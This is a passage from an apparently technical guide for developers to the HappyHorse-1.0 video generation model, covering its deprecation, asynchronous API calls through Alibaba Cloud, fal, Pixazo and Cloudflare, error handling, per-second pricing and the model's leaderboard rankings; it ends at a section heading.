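That changed on 6 August, when Alibaba Cloud listed Wan3.0, from its other line of video models. Wan3.0 can generate up to 30 seconds of video and handles references and editing. This may explain why Runware, which offers generation and editing under a single HappyHorse name, now tells customers to move to Wan3.0 rather than HappyHorse 1.1.

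By 6 December, Runware had marked HappyHorse-1.0 as deprecated, meaning it still worked but customers should stop relying on it. Runware wrote that the model "will be deactivated on" but left the date blank.

Two days later, Alibaba released HappyWan. According to ITHome's *阿里巴巴推出AI视频生成模型HappyWan* (2026), Alibaba describes it as a new model that builds on Wan and HappyHorse, with a redesigned architecture. It can generate 45 seconds of video at once and accepts up to 70 reference files, including 10 audio files. Yicai's launch-day report, *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (2026), lists the model's own website, several Qwen services and the platforms LibTV and Flova as places to use it, but not fal, Pixazo or Cloudflare.

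None of the four providers is known to have set a shutdown date for HappyHorse-1.0. fal still offered the model in late October, and Cloudflare still listed it in late September. The latest evidence for Pixazo is its documentation from mid-June. Alibaba probably still ran the model in early December, since Runware was still planning to deactivate it then and the weights were never public.

In its *Model decommissioning policy*, Alibaba Cloud promises at least three months' notice before retiring stable models and 14 days for previews. HappyHorse-1.0 appears to count as stable, because its name contains none of the words that mark a preview. If Alibaba announced its retirement on 8 December 2026, the service should continue until at least early March 2027.

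Alibaba Cloud may already have announced HappyHorse-1.0's retirement. It has scheduled a group of models for retirement on 19 January 2027 and names them in separate notices. The Model Monitoring page in a customer's account shows whether they are using a model that is due to retire. Alibaba also promises to contact anyone who has called such a model in the previous three months.

New users lose access on the first day of the three-month notice period, and Alibaba may gradually reduce how many requests existing customers can send. A company that planned a large batch of videos for the final month might not be able to finish it.

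Customers of an outside provider also depend on how that provider retires models. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026), published on 8 May, postponed the retirement of the language model Kimi K2.5 from 10 May to 30 May. After that date, Cloudflare would automatically send requests for it to Kimi K2.6, which cost more. The notice covers a different Cloudflare service, so HappyHorse may follow other rules. But if a provider redirected video requests in the same way, a developer's program would keep running while the style of the clips and the bill changed.

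Developers can prepare to switch models by keeping the model name in a settings file, so that they don't have to rewrite the program. APIYI says that existing Wan code works with HappyHorse when only the model name changes, because both use the DashScope interface. Switching from HappyHorse to Wan may be almost as easy, although settings such as the permitted clip length can differ. The clips will look different, so a company partway through an advertising series should finish it on 1.0 or remake a few of the old clips on the new model before it switches.

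## Sending a request and collecting the video

HappyHorse-1.0 typically takes one to five minutes to make a clip, according to Alibaba Cloud. Many servers close a connection that carries no data for about a minute, so Alibaba Cloud's API immediately returns a task number, and the developer's program collects the video later. Programmers call this an asynchronous request.

The outside providers handle the wait for a video differently, and the easiest way to compare them is to send each the same request. The example request is for a five-second widescreen clip at 720P of a paper boat on a rainy street, with the seed set to 42.

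### Through Alibaba Cloud's own API

The program first creates a task by sending this text to Alibaba Cloud's server:

```json
{
  "model": "happyhorse-1.0-t2v",
  "input": {"prompt": "A paper boat drifts down a rainy street at dusk"},
  "parameters": {
    "duration": 5, "resolution": "720P", "ratio": "16:9",
    "seed": 42, "watermark": false
  }
}
```

Text-to-video and video edit share one address, so the model name on the first line decides which version runs.

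The request also needs three headers, short labelled lines sent with it. One gives the format of the text (JSON) and another contains the key. The third, `X-DashScope-Async: enable`, specifies asynchronous processing. It is compulsory even though HappyHorse offers only asynchronous processing over HTTP. Qwen Cloud's *HappyHorse*, on Alibaba's other documentation site, lists the same requirement.

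If Alibaba Cloud accepts the request, the reply contains a `task_id` and the status PENDING. The program should save the ID to a database before doing anything else. If it then crashes, it can restart and check the same task instead of paying for a second clip. Alibaba Cloud tells developers not to create duplicate tasks while they wait.

The developer then polls the server, checking at intervals whether the task is finished. Alibaba Cloud suggests an interval of about 15 seconds, so a typical clip takes between 4 and 20 checks. The status normally moves from PENDING to RUNNING and then to SUCCEEDED or FAILED. There is also a CANCELED status, but the reference doesn't describe any way to cancel a task, so a developer who notices a typo in the prompt will probably have to let the clip finish.

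Once the task succeeds, the reply includes a link to an MP4 file. The link works for 24 hours, after which Alibaba Cloud deletes the video. The task number also expires after 24 hours, so the developer can't use it to get a new link later. The program should copy each video to permanent storage as soon as it is ready.

The times in the reply are in China's time zone, UTC+8. A program that reads them as UTC will calculate each link's expiry time as eight hours too late.

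The download link in the sample reply points to storage in Beijing, although the code on the page is for Singapore. Alibaba may have pasted in a reply from a Beijing test, but a company that chose Singapore because of rules on data location should check the server name in the first real download link it receives.

### Through fal

fal supplies a client library, a package of ready-made code that sends the request, checks the queue and returns the result. In JavaScript, the whole exchange looks like this:

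```js
const clip = await fal.subscribe("alibaba/happy-horse/text-to-video", {
  input: {
    prompt: "A paper boat drifts down a rainy street at dusk",
    aspect_ratio: "16:9", resolution: "720p", duration: 5, seed: 42
  }
});
```

The developer doesn't have to write a polling loop or set an asynchronous header. All the settings go under `input`, where Alibaba's `ratio` becomes `aspect_ratio` and its `720P` becomes `720p`.

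The program still has to keep running until the clip is ready. For anything longer than a few seconds, fal recommends submitting the request to the queue and collecting the result separately. The first call then returns a `request_id`, which works like Alibaba's task number.

The queue has three statuses: IN_QUEUE, IN_PROGRESS and COMPLETED. According to fal's *Asynchronous Inference*, a failed request also ends as COMPLETED, but with an extra `error` field. A program that treats COMPLETED as success could therefore try to download a video that doesn't exist.

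If a machine fails while working on a request, fal requeues the request and retries it up to ten times, so the developer should not resend it in the meantime. The developer also should not resend a request when the client library reaches a time limit the developer set, because the library stops waiting but the server may still be making the clip.

Developers can cancel a request at fal. If it is still waiting, fal removes it immediately. If it has already started, fal sends a stop signal, but the clip may still finish.

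According to fal, new accounts can run only two requests at a time, and buying credits raises the limit to as many as 40. Requests over the limit wait in a queue. A new customer can therefore request 50 clips at once, but the last ones will probably take much longer than a single test clip would.

The result contains the seed and a link to the video. One of fal's sample results labels the video as a PNG image, while another labels it as MP4. The PNG label is probably a placeholder, but a developer whose program checks file types should look at a real result first.

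fal does not have Alibaba's fixed 24-hour limit. The developer can set how long the file lasts with a header called `X-Fal-Object-Lifecycle-Preference`, and fal cannot recover a file after it expires. fal separately stores the request and its result, including the prompt and the link, for 90 days by default. In May, fal gave the default as 30 days. This history can help a developer find a lost link, but the link is useless if the file has already expired.

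With any provider, the key belongs on the developer's server. If a phone app or web page contains the key, a user can extract it and make videos at the developer's expense. The app should send its request to the developer's server, which adds the key and forwards it.

### Through Pixazo

Pixazo works much like Alibaba Cloud, but with different names. The key goes in the `Ocp-Apim-Subscription-Key` header, and each version of the model has its own address, so the request doesn't include a model name. Pixazo also doesn't need an asynchronous header.

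For text-to-video, the prompt and settings sit side by side:

```json
{
  "prompt": "A paper boat drifts down a rainy street at dusk",
  "duration": 5, "resolution": "720P", "ratio": "16:9", "seed": 42
}
```

Pixazo's other three versions use Alibaba's arrangement, with separate `input` and `parameters` groups, so a developer who starts with text-to-video and later adds image-to-video can't just add a picture to the same request.

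Pixazo replies with a `request_id`, the status QUEUED and a `polling_url`, the address to check for the result. Pixazo suggests checking it every 5 to 10 seconds. The status then changes to PROCESSING and finally to COMPLETED, FAILED or ERROR. Unlike on fal, COMPLETED means that the video is ready.

The link to the video is in a list called `media_url`, even though there is only one clip. Pixazo's documentation does not give an expiry time for the file, so it is safest to download it immediately.

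### Using a webhook instead of polling

With a webhook, the developer gives the provider an address on their own server, and the provider sends a message there when the clip is ready. At fal, the developer adds the address as `webhookUrl` when submitting the request. At Pixazo, the address goes in a header called `X-Webhook-URL`. Alibaba Cloud's HappyHorse references describe only polling.

Webhooks save many status checks when a company makes hundreds of clips, but the same message can arrive twice. If the developer's server receives a message but its acknowledgement gets lost, the provider will assume delivery failed and send the message again. A program that doesn't check for duplicates might then publish the same advertisement twice or charge the developer's customer for two clips. Developers can prevent this by recording each `request_id` and ignoring any later message with the same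 ID.

A fal message also contains a `gateway_request_id`, which can differ from the `request_id` if fal had to retry the generation. The `request_id` is the right one to match.

fal has changed its rules for repeat deliveries since the launch. In May, fal made ten further attempts over two hours. By December, fal allowed up to 31 but stopped about an hour after the clip was finished, or after about six minutes if the result was 10 KB or larger. A HappyHorse result is mostly a link and a few numbers, so the one-hour limit should normally apply. If the developer's server is down for longer than that, the program will have to ask the queue for the result.

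fal permanently drops a message if the webhook address redirects, even if the only difference is a slash at the end. It also rejects addresses on private networks, so a program running on a developer's laptop needs a public address to receive webhooks. Pixazo accepts only addresses that start with https.

Anyone who discovers a webhook address could send it a fake message. fal signs its messages so that the developer's server can check where they came from, and recommends rejecting any whose timestamp is more than five minutes from the current time. Pixazo does not document a signature, so a cautious developer can confirm the result at the status address before using it.

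Pixazo also has a "sync" mode, which sends a message every time Pixazo checks on the task. This is useful for a progress display, but it normally produces several messages about one clip.

### Through Cloudflare

Cloudflare needs only one call, and the reply to that call contains the finished video:

```js
const clip = await env.AI.run("alibaba/hh1-t2v", {
  prompt: "A paper boat drifts down a rainy street at dusk",
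  resolution: "720P", ratio: "16:9", duration: 5, seed: 42
});
```

This form is for programs that run on Cloudflare's platform. Other programs can send an ordinary web request with an account number and a token. In both cases, the sample reply in Cloudflare's documentation contains the state "Completed" and a link to the clip.

This code is the shortest of the four, but the program presumably has to hold the connection open while Alibaba generates the clip. A developer should therefore set a timeout of at least five minutes and run the call in the background so that the customer's page doesn't freeze.

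The reply doesn't include a task number. If the connection breaks after three minutes, the program can't check on the clip, and a second call will probably start another one. For a large batch, Alibaba Cloud, fal and Pixazo are safer because the developer can save a task number and use it to collect the video later.

Older code for Cloudflare may include an extra setting that selects a gateway called "default". Cloudflare's samples included this setting in May, but later samples don't.

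### Settings to check when changing provider

Most settings have the same meaning everywhere, but names and defaults vary. The table covers text-to-video.

| | Alibaba Cloud | fal | Pixazo | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the shape setting | `ratio` | `aspect_ratio` | `ratio` | `ratio` |
| Default resolution | 1080P | 1080p | 1080P | Not stated |
| Default length | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | Not stated |
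| Watermark by default | Yes | No such setting | No | Not stated |
| Longest prompt | 2,500 characters | 2,500 characters | 5,000 Latin or 2,500 Chinese characters | 2,500 characters |
| Result includes the seed | No | Yes | No | No |

The watermark is the easiest difference to miss because the request succeeds either way. It is best to set `watermark` to false in every request to a provider that supports it.

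It is also best to set the resolution explicitly. If a developer moves the example to fal without setting it, the clip will come back at 1080p, which costs more than 720p.

Pixazo's and Alibaba Cloud's prompt limits conflict for English text, because Alibaba counts each letter as a full character, according to its video-edit reference. If Pixazo passes the prompt on unchanged, as seems likely, Alibaba could cut more than a third of a 4,000-character prompt without the customer finding out.

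A developer who moves image-to-video code from Cloudflare to Pixazo or Alibaba Cloud should remove `negative_prompt`, because neither lists it. The new provider might reject it, or ignore it and leave the developer thinking it still works.

fal has a content check, `enable_safety_checker`, which is on by default. It covers both the input and the finished clip, and only accounts with fal's permission can turn it off. Code copied from fal will need to drop this setting, because the other three don't list it.

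The seed is the easiest setting to carry over between providers, since all four accept the same range of numbers. fal recommends setting it for "reproducible outputs", and Cloudflare uses similar wording for its example with seed 42. Alibaba Cloud warns that results may still differ, so a developer who likes a clip should save the file and not count on making it again.

Recording the seed is still worthwhile. If the developer doesn't set one, fal chooses one and returns it with the result. Alibaba Cloud also chooses one, but its documented response doesn't include it, so the developer has to set the seed in advance to know it.

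### Common failures and how to recognise them

A request can fail immediately or after the provider has accepted it, so the program needs to check both the first reply and the final status. Some errors have misleading names, and one problem produces no error.

| Problem | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| The key and address belong to different regions | Alibaba Cloud: error 401, `InvalidApiKey` |
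| The asynchronous header is missing | Alibaba Cloud: error 403, with a message about synchronous calls |
| The image or video is at a private link | Alibaba Cloud: a download or URL error; fal: error 422 for an image it can't load |
| The prompt is too long | Alibaba Cloud and Pixazo: no error, but the end of the prompt has no effect |
| The account has too little money | Alibaba Cloud: `Arrearage`; Pixazo: error 402 |
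| The task is more than 24 hours old | Alibaba Cloud: status UNKNOWN |
| A webhook message arrives twice | fal and Pixazo: the same `request_id` again |

The region error looks like a bad key, so a developer might create a new key in the same region and get the same error. Checking the address first is better. In the April documentation, the server name for Singapore contains "dashscope-intl", while the one for Beijing has only "dashscope". According to its *Error codes*, Alibaba Cloud has since introduced separate addresses for each customer workspace and recommends switching to them, but the old ones still work.

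If a request fails with error 403 and the message "current user api does not support synchronous calls", the header is missing and adding it fixes the error. This can look like a permission problem because 403 normally means that access is denied.

Private links can cause problems for the three versions that use images or video. A link may open for a developer who is logged in to their company's file storage, while Alibaba's server gets a login page. Opening the link in a private browser window is a quick way to check whether it works without a login. Even a public link can fail, because some websites block automated downloads and connections into China can time out. Alibaba Cloud suggests moving the file to its own storage in mainland China or using its temporary upload space. Developers using fal can avoid the problem by uploading the file through the client library.

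An over-long prompt is harder to detect. Alibaba Cloud's finished task includes an `orig_prompt` field, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether it shows the prompt before or after it was cut. Counting the characters before sending is more dependable. Cloudflare sets a formal maximum of 2,500 characters for the prompt, so it may reject a longer one instead of cutting it, which would make the mistake visible.

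When an Alibaba Cloud account is overdue, the request fails with the code `Arrearage`. The message begins with "Access denied", which again suggests a problem with the key. After the customer pays, the balance may take a few minutes to update, so an immediate retry can also fail.

UNKNOWN can also mean that no task ever had that number, for example because the program saved it incorrectly. If the number is right and the task is over 24 hours old, the clip is lost and the developer has to make a new one.

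Alibaba Cloud may also refuse a prompt or picture because of its content, with the code `DataInspectionFailed`. Sending the same material again is unlikely to help. Error 429 means the customer has sent too many requests or reached a quota. If the cause is the request rate, the program should wait longer between attempts and stop after a fixed number.

The hardest case is a connection that breaks just after the program sends a request. Alibaba may have created the task, but the program never received the task number. Alibaba Cloud advises customers to find out what happened before sending the request again, and to contact support if they can't. It may be easier to accept the risk of paying twice for one short clip, but with a batch of several hundred, the program should stop so a person can check.

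### Which failures cost money

fal has the most detailed rules, but they don't quite agree. Its billing page promises that customers pay only for successful results and never for server errors or time in the queue. The answers to common questions from fal also rule out charges for server errors, but add that fal may charge for invalid input if a machine had already started work on it. The second rule is more specific, so a developer should assume that a bad image could cost something and check files before sending them.

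Pixazo does not charge for a request that ends in ERROR, which it describes as a system error. It does not promise the same for a request that ends in FAILED. A developer can find out whether Pixazo charged for a FAILED request by comparing the wallet balance before and after it.

Alibaba Cloud probably doesn't charge for failed tasks. According to its reference, it bills by the number of seconds given in the reply and counts only successful results. Cloudflare's HappyHorse pages don't give a billing rule for failed tasks.

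None of these rules helps a developer who loses a clip after the provider has made it. If a link expires, or a program sends a duplicate request or stops waiting too early, the customer may pay for a video that nobody uses.

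## Working out what a clip costs

The price of a HappyHorse-1.0 clip is its length in seconds multiplied by the rate for the chosen resolution, so developers can calculate it before sending a request. When fal opened access on 27 April 2026, it charged $0.14 per second at 720p and $0.28 at 1080p, with no minimum spend or subscription.

| Length of clip | 720p at fal | 1080p at fal |
|---|---|---|
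| 3 seconds | $0.42 | $0.84 |
| 5 seconds | $0.70 | $1.40 |
| 10 seconds | $1.40 | $2.80 |
| 15 seconds | $2.10 | $4.20 |

fal lists no extra charge for sound or for a particular aspect ratio. It doesn't list a fee per request either, so three five-second clips cost the same as one 15-second clip.

### Launch prices at other providers

Alibaba's own rates were probably $0.14 per second at 720p and $0.24 at 1080p. According to OkMiku's *Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0*, Model Studio listed the model on 27 April at $0.14 to $0.24 per second, depending on resolution. MindStudio, a platform for building AI applications, gives the same range and names Alibaba Cloud as the provider.

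Both are secondary sources, but other resellers' prices support them. AI/ML API charged $0.182 and $0.312, exactly 1.3 times $0.14 and $0.24. Segmind's *HappyHorse 1.0 Pricing* lists $0.175 and $0.30, exactly 1.25 times the same figures. Both companies most likely started from Alibaba's rates and added a fixed margin.

Before placing a large order, a company should still confirm the rate with Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists only standard prices, and promotions appear in the Model Studio console. Prices can also vary by region. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max language model, for example, costs about 25% more in Singapore than in Beijing.

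Pixazo seems to have charged the same as Alibaba for making new clips. *HappyHorse 1.0 API*, a May copy of Pixazo's documentation, lists the prices that were missing in June: $0.14 and $0.24 for text-to-video, image-to-video and reference-to-video. The copy has a pages.dev address, but its requests and limits largely match those on Pixazo's own site, so it is probably a test version of the same page.

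Pixazo also advertised a 30% launch discount in the blog post where it wrongly described HappyHorse as an image model. If the discount applied to video, a five-second clip at 1080p would have cost $0.84 instead of $1.20. New customers get $5 in credit with their first payment, enough for seven five-second clips at 720p.

In May, Cloudflare showed its price for HappyHorse-1.0 only in the customer dashboard, and no figure appears to be public. Customers who bring their own Alibaba Cloud key would presumably pay Alibaba's rate.

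Several other resellers charged the same as fal. WaveSpeedAI listed five seconds at $0.70 for 720p and $1.40 for 1080p. In May, Atlas Cloud's *HappyHorse 1.0 API Pricing* compared four resellers and found identical rates at fal, WaveSpeedAI and Atlas Cloud itself. The fourth, Kie, charged slightly more at 720p and slightly less at 1080p.

| Provider | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second | Five seconds at 1080p |
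|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud (reported) | $0.14 | $0.24 | $1.20 |
| Pixazo | $0.14 | $0.24 | $1.20 |
| Kie | about $0.155 | about $0.265 | about $1.33 |
| fal, WaveSpeedAI, Atlas Cloud | $0.14 | $0.28 | $1.40 |
| Segmind | $0.175 | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| AI/ML API | $0.182 | $0.312 | $1.56 |
| Cloudflare | Dashboard only | Dashboard only | Unknown |

At 720p, fal charged no more than Alibaba's reported rate. At 1080p, it charged about 17% more, or an extra $200 for 1,000 five-second clips.

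A reseller may list different prices on different pages. Segmind, for example, advertised HappyHorse-1.0 at $0.2002 and $0.3432 per second, about 14% above the rates on its pricing page. Checking the first real charge is the best way to find out which rates apply.

Some sellers price clips in credits, so buyers have to convert credits to dollars before comparing prices. Kie charges 31 credits per second at 720p, and each credit is worth about half a cent. EvoLink charges 9.4427 credits per second at 720p and 1.778 times as many at 1080p.

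Atlas Cloud found that Alibaba's Qwen service was the cheapest way to make paid clips, using credits with a list price of 4.50 yuan each. A pack of 500 was discounted by 57%, to about 970 yuan ($142 at the exchange rate in May). The pack expires after 90 days, and a customer who had used only half of it by then would lose most of the discount. Developers would also need to check whether such credits cover API requests before buying them.

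### The cost of a usable clip

Providers charge for every clip the model finishes, even if the kettle melts into the presenter's hand. For budgeting, the cost per usable clip is more helpful:

**cost per usable clip = price of one clip ÷ share of clips kept**

A five-second clip at 1080p costs $1.40 at fal. If one in four is good enough, each usable clip costs $1.40 ÷ 0.25 = $5.60. If half are good enough, it costs $2.80. The share depends on the subject and on how demanding the customer is, so a developer has to measure it on their own prompts.

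The $5.60 is an average, and a single clip can cost much more. With a one-in-four success rate, four attempts will produce nothing usable almost a third of the time. A developer who wants a 90% chance of at least one usable clip needs to budget for eight attempts, or $11.20.

Drafting at 720p can reduce the cost. EvoLink recommends 720p for testing prompts and 1080p once the creative direction is settled, and Segmind gives similar advice. At fal, three five-second drafts at 720p and one final clip at 1080p cost 3 × $0.70 + $1.40 = $3.50, which is $2.10 less than the $5.60 average.

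But that sum is right only if the first 1080p clip is usable. The model generates the final clip from scratch and may not reproduce the draft the developer liked, even with the same seed.

A widescreen frame at 1080p has 2.25 times as many pixels as one at 720p, so the model probably starts from a larger pattern of random noise. The same seed can then produce a different pattern, and the model may place the presenter elsewhere or move the camera differently. Alibaba hasn't explained how HappyHorse uses the seed at each resolution, and some shots may change less than others.

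If the drafts don't improve the prompt and only one final clip in four is usable, the average cost rises to $2.10 + $5.60 = $7.70, which is more than making every attempt at 1080p. Three drafts save money only if they raise the share of usable final clips above 40%.

Shorter drafts pay for themselves more easily. Three drafts of three seconds each cost $1.26 in total, so they break even if the share of usable final clips rises from 25% to about 33%. They work well for checking lighting or a character's clothes, but may be too short to show a complete action.

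Image-to-video is a better way to keep a good draft's composition. The developer can save the draft's opening frame and use it as the first frame of a new 1080p clip. The movement and sound will still be new, and the opening may look a little soft because the saved frame has only 720p detail.

Segmind gives the example of an agency that makes 15 drafts at 720p and five final clips at 1080p each week, all five seconds long. At fal's rates, this would cost $17.50 a week, compared with $28 if all 20 clips were made at 1080p. If half the final clips were unusable, the agency would need about ten to get five good ones, and the weekly cost would rise to $24.50.

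Length also affects the cost per usable clip, because more can go wrong in a longer clip. Suppose each five-second stretch has an 80% chance of being good, and faults occur independently. A 15-second clip would then be good throughout only 51% of the time, and each usable one would cost $8.20 on average. Three usable five-second clips made separately would cost $5.25 on average, because the developer would need to regenerate only the bad ones. However, the developer would have to edit them together, and the presenter or the voice might not match between clips.

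### What an edit costs

Alibaba Cloud charges for both the source clip and the edited result, so a 10-second edit of a 10-second clip is billed as 20 seconds. In the sample response in its video editing reference, the source and result each last 6.62 seconds, and the billing field shows 13.24 seconds.

The written description of that field is less clear because it mentions only the duration "of the generated video", but the sample figures show that the total includes both clips. EvoLink's *HappyHorse 1.0 Video-Edit 视频编辑* gives the same rule for its own customers, who pay the rate multiplied by the combined input and output duration.

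If Alibaba applies its reported rates to edits, a 10-second edit costs $2.80 at 720p or $4.80 at 1080p. Changing the kettle's color to red in a finished advertisement would therefore cost twice as much as generating a new 10-second clip. The edit may still be cheaper if a new clip would take several attempts, and it is more likely to preserve the presenter's performance.

EvoLink bills for at most 30 seconds per edit, 15 for the source and 15 for the result, because the model ignores anything after the first 15 seconds of a source. At Alibaba's reported rates, that would come to $4.20 or $7.20.

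Other providers use different rules:

- **fal** charges for each second of "generated video". Read literally, this makes a 10-second edit $1.40 at 720p or $2.80 at 1080p, but the launch page has no separate rule for edits.
- **Atlas Cloud** lists $0.14 per second of generated video in Atlas Cloud's *HappyHorse 1.0 Video-edit*, or $1.40 for a 10-second edit at that rate.
- **Pixazo** has higher rates for edits, $0.16 at 720p and $0.26 at 1080p, but Pixazo doesn't specify whether the source counts. A 10-second edit at 720p could therefore cost $1.60 or $3.20.
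- **ModelsLab** charged $0.35 and $0.70 per generated second, according to ModelsLab's *happyhorse-1.0-v2v* (2026). A 10-second edit there would cost $3.50 or $7.00.

A reseller that charges only for the result could lose money on an edit. If it pays Alibaba's reported rate for 20 seconds at 720p, the edit costs it $2.80, twice what it would collect at $0.14 for each second of the result. The reseller may have a discount, accept the loss, or charge for the source too without making this clear on its price page.

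A developer can check whether the source clip is billed as well as the result by editing a three-second clip at 720p and comparing the account balance before and after. At fal, the edit should cost $0.42 if only the result is billed and $0.84 if the source is billed too. ModelsLab's higher rate may already include the source.

Trimming the source video also saves money. If only four seconds of a 10-second clip need changing, the developer can cut out that part, edit it and put it back. At Alibaba's reported 1080p rate, the edit would cost $1.92 instead of $4.80. The part has to last at least three seconds, and the developer needs to check the joins because the colours or movement may not match exactly.

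Developers who use Alibaba Cloud directly can record the cost of each clip automatically. The `usage` part of the API's reply contains the billed `duration` and the resolution, labelled `SR`. For new clips and edits, the charge before any discount is the duration multiplied by the rate for that resolution.

### How prices changed with version 1.1

HappyHorse 1.1, released in June, cut the price of 1080p video. Cloudflare lists version 1.1 at $0.14 per second at 720p and $0.18 at 1080p. A five-second 1080p clip costs $0.90, compared with $1.20 for version 1.0 at Alibaba's reported rate and $1.40 at fal. The default rate is also $0.18, so a developer who wants the lower price has to request 720p.

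AI/ML API's *Happy Horse 1.1* lists a similar reduction at 1080p, from $0.312 per second for version 1.0 to $0.234 for version 1.1, while the 720p rate stayed at $0.182. Both version 1.1 rates are again exactly 1.3 times a lower rate, this time Cloudflare's $0.14 at 720p and $0.18 at 1080p. Alibaba itself therefore probably charges the same as Cloudflare for version 1.1.

Segmind may not have passed on the reduction. Its *HappyHorse 1.1 Pricing* has the same table as its page for version 1.0. Five seconds at 1080p costs $1.50, two thirds more than at Cloudflare. The table may be out of date, so a buyer should check the first charge.

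Pika, a video generation company that also sells access to Alibaba's models, charges even less for version 1.1, at $0.098 for 720p and $0.126 for 1080p. Both prices are exactly 30% below Cloudflare's, which suggests a discount that may not last.

Drafts are less worthwhile at Cloudflare's rates because the price gap between resolutions is smaller. Three five-second drafts at 720p cost $2.10, while each attempt at 1080p costs $0.90. If one in four 1080p attempts would be usable without drafts, drafting saves money only if it raises that share above 60%. Making every attempt at 1080p will often be simpler.

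### Comparison with other models

HappyHorse-1.0 cost more than Alibaba's Wan 2.7. Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-t2v* lists Singapore rates of about 0.73 yuan per second at 720p and 1.10 yuan at 1080p for Wan 2.7. At the May exchange rate, a five-second clip would cost about $0.54 at 720p or $0.81 at 1080p, compared with $0.70 or $1.20 for HappyHorse at Alibaba's reported rates. The price list includes a version of Wan 2.7 from June 2026, so its rates may differ from April's. Wan 2.7 also accepts audio input, which HappyHorse-1.0 does not.

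Google's Veo 3.1 Lite appears to cost even less. In *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported paying $0.40 for an eight-second clip at 720p, or $0.05 per second. A HappyHorse clip of the same length and resolution costs $1.12 at fal. The Veo price comes from one customer's bill, so a buyer should confirm it against Google's current price list.

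Comparisons should also use prices that include sound. According to Segmind, adding audio raises the price by 50% for Kling 3.0 Pro and 100% for the standard Veo 3.1, while HappyHorse's price already includes it. Segmind sells HappyHorse, so it has a reason to stress this difference, but the difference could change which model is cheapest for a clip of a talking presenter.

A low price per second can still lead to a high bill if most clips are unusable. At the prices above, HappyHorse on fal would match Veo 3.1 Lite's cost per usable clip only if its share of usable clips were 2.8 times as large. For example, if 30% of the Veo clips were usable, 84% of the HappyHorse clips would have to be.

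## Checking the claims about rank, architecture and speed

fal launched HappyHorse-1.0 with three claims: first place in a blind ranking, a 40-layer design that makes picture and sound together, and a 1080p clip in about 38 seconds. The first place was real, but it covered clips without sound. With sound, HappyHorse was roughly level with its main rival, Seedance 2.0. The other two claims match a paper about a different model, daVinci-MagiHuman, so closely that they probably come from it. In the providers' own examples, clips took between 80 and 154 seconds.

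### How blind votes become a score

In each of the Video Arena's blind votes, both clips come from the same prompt. An Elo rating, a method borrowed from chess, turns thousands of these votes into one score per model. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

**A's expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))**

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A 14-point lead raises the leader's chance to about 52%, and a 60-point lead raises it to about 59%, so even a clear leader loses about four contests in ten.

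Only the gap between two models' scores is meaningful, because the ranking site sets the scale by fixing one model's score at a round number. Each category has its own pool of votes, so scores can't be compared across categories. HappyHorse's launch scores of 1333 for text-to-video and 1392 for image-to-video, for example, don't show that it was better at image-to-video.

In the simplest form of Elo, which fal describes on its product page, the winner of each contest gains points and the loser loses some. Artificial Analysis now uses a Bradley-Terry model, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. This model finds the scores that best fit all the votes together, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the result.

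The voters have also changed since spring, when Artificial Analysis described the ranking as the result of "blind user votes". Public votes no longer affect any of its video rankings, which now count only votes from private evaluators it has screened. About one in five contests in a session is a check with an agreed answer, and the site discards the whole session if the evaluator fails these checks. Each clip must play for at least eight seconds before anyone can vote.

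### The launch scores and why they differ

fal's press release of 27 April gave the scores as 1333 and 1392 and noted that both were for clips without audio. Other pages printed higher numbers for the same category, mostly because they copied the live table on different days.

| Text-to-video without sound | HappyHorse-1.0 | Seedance 2.0 | Gap | Expected wins for HappyHorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
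| fal's launch figure | 1333 | 1273 | 60 | 59% |
| 7 April, evening | 1347 | 1273 | 74 | 60% |
| 8 April | 1355 | 1273 | 82 | 62% |
| 10 April | 1374 | 1273 | 101 | 64% |
| May or June | 1357 | 1273 | 84 | 62% |

The 7 April figure comes from Machine Heart's *HappyHorse 1.0 Tops AI Video Ranking, Leaving Seedance 2.0 74 Points Behind*. The next comes from *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a post on a site for programmers, and the 10 April figure comes from Cutout.Pro's *HappyHorse-1.0 vs Seedance 2.0* (2026). The last row comes from Artificial Analysis itself. fal's release doesn't give a score for Seedance, so the first row uses 1273, the score in every other row.

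fal seems to have used an old reading. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is HappyHorse-1.0?* had already printed 1333 and 1392 in early April, about three weeks before fal's release. About a day after that post, Dora (2026), in *Why Is HappyHorse-1.0 Suddenly #1 on Video Leaderboard?*, gave 1357 and 1402. fal's product page warns that its scores "reflect early vote counts", and in this case the early count made the model look slightly weaker than later ones did.

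HappyHorse's 82-point lead over Seedance was far too large for chance to explain. On 8 April, its score was based on 5,062 samples and had a margin of error of 11 points either way, while Seedance's margin was 8. These margins cover only random variation in the votes, so they don't indicate whether the Arena's prompts resemble the clips a particular developer needs.

### The category with sound

HappyHorse's clips come with a soundtrack, so the ranking without sound is a poor guide to what developers were buying. A shop that wants silent product clips can still use that ranking and remove the sound. For videos of a talking presenter, the ranking with sound matters more, and HappyHorse had no clear lead in it.

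WaveSpeedAI's early figures put HappyHorse second in both categories with sound, at 1205 for text-to-video and 1161 for image-to-video. A day or so later, Dora reported a gap of only two points between the top two in image-to-video, 1160 to 1158. Later that spring, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put HappyHorse ahead in text-to-video with sound but behind Seedance 2.0 in image-to-video, by 1168 to 1182, a 14-point gap that predicts Seedance would win 52% of comparisons.

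The closest thing to an official launch-period figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from May or June. It lists Seedance first and HappyHorse second, both with a score of 1211. The margins of error were 9 points for Seedance and 10 for HappyHorse, so Artificial Analysis gave each a possible rank of first or second. Both were more than 110 points ahead of a version of Kling 3.0 in third place. With that lead, either would beat it about 66% of the time.

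So "top-ranked model" was accurate for silent clips, and "one of the top two" would have been accurate for clips with sound.

### Where HappyHorse stands now

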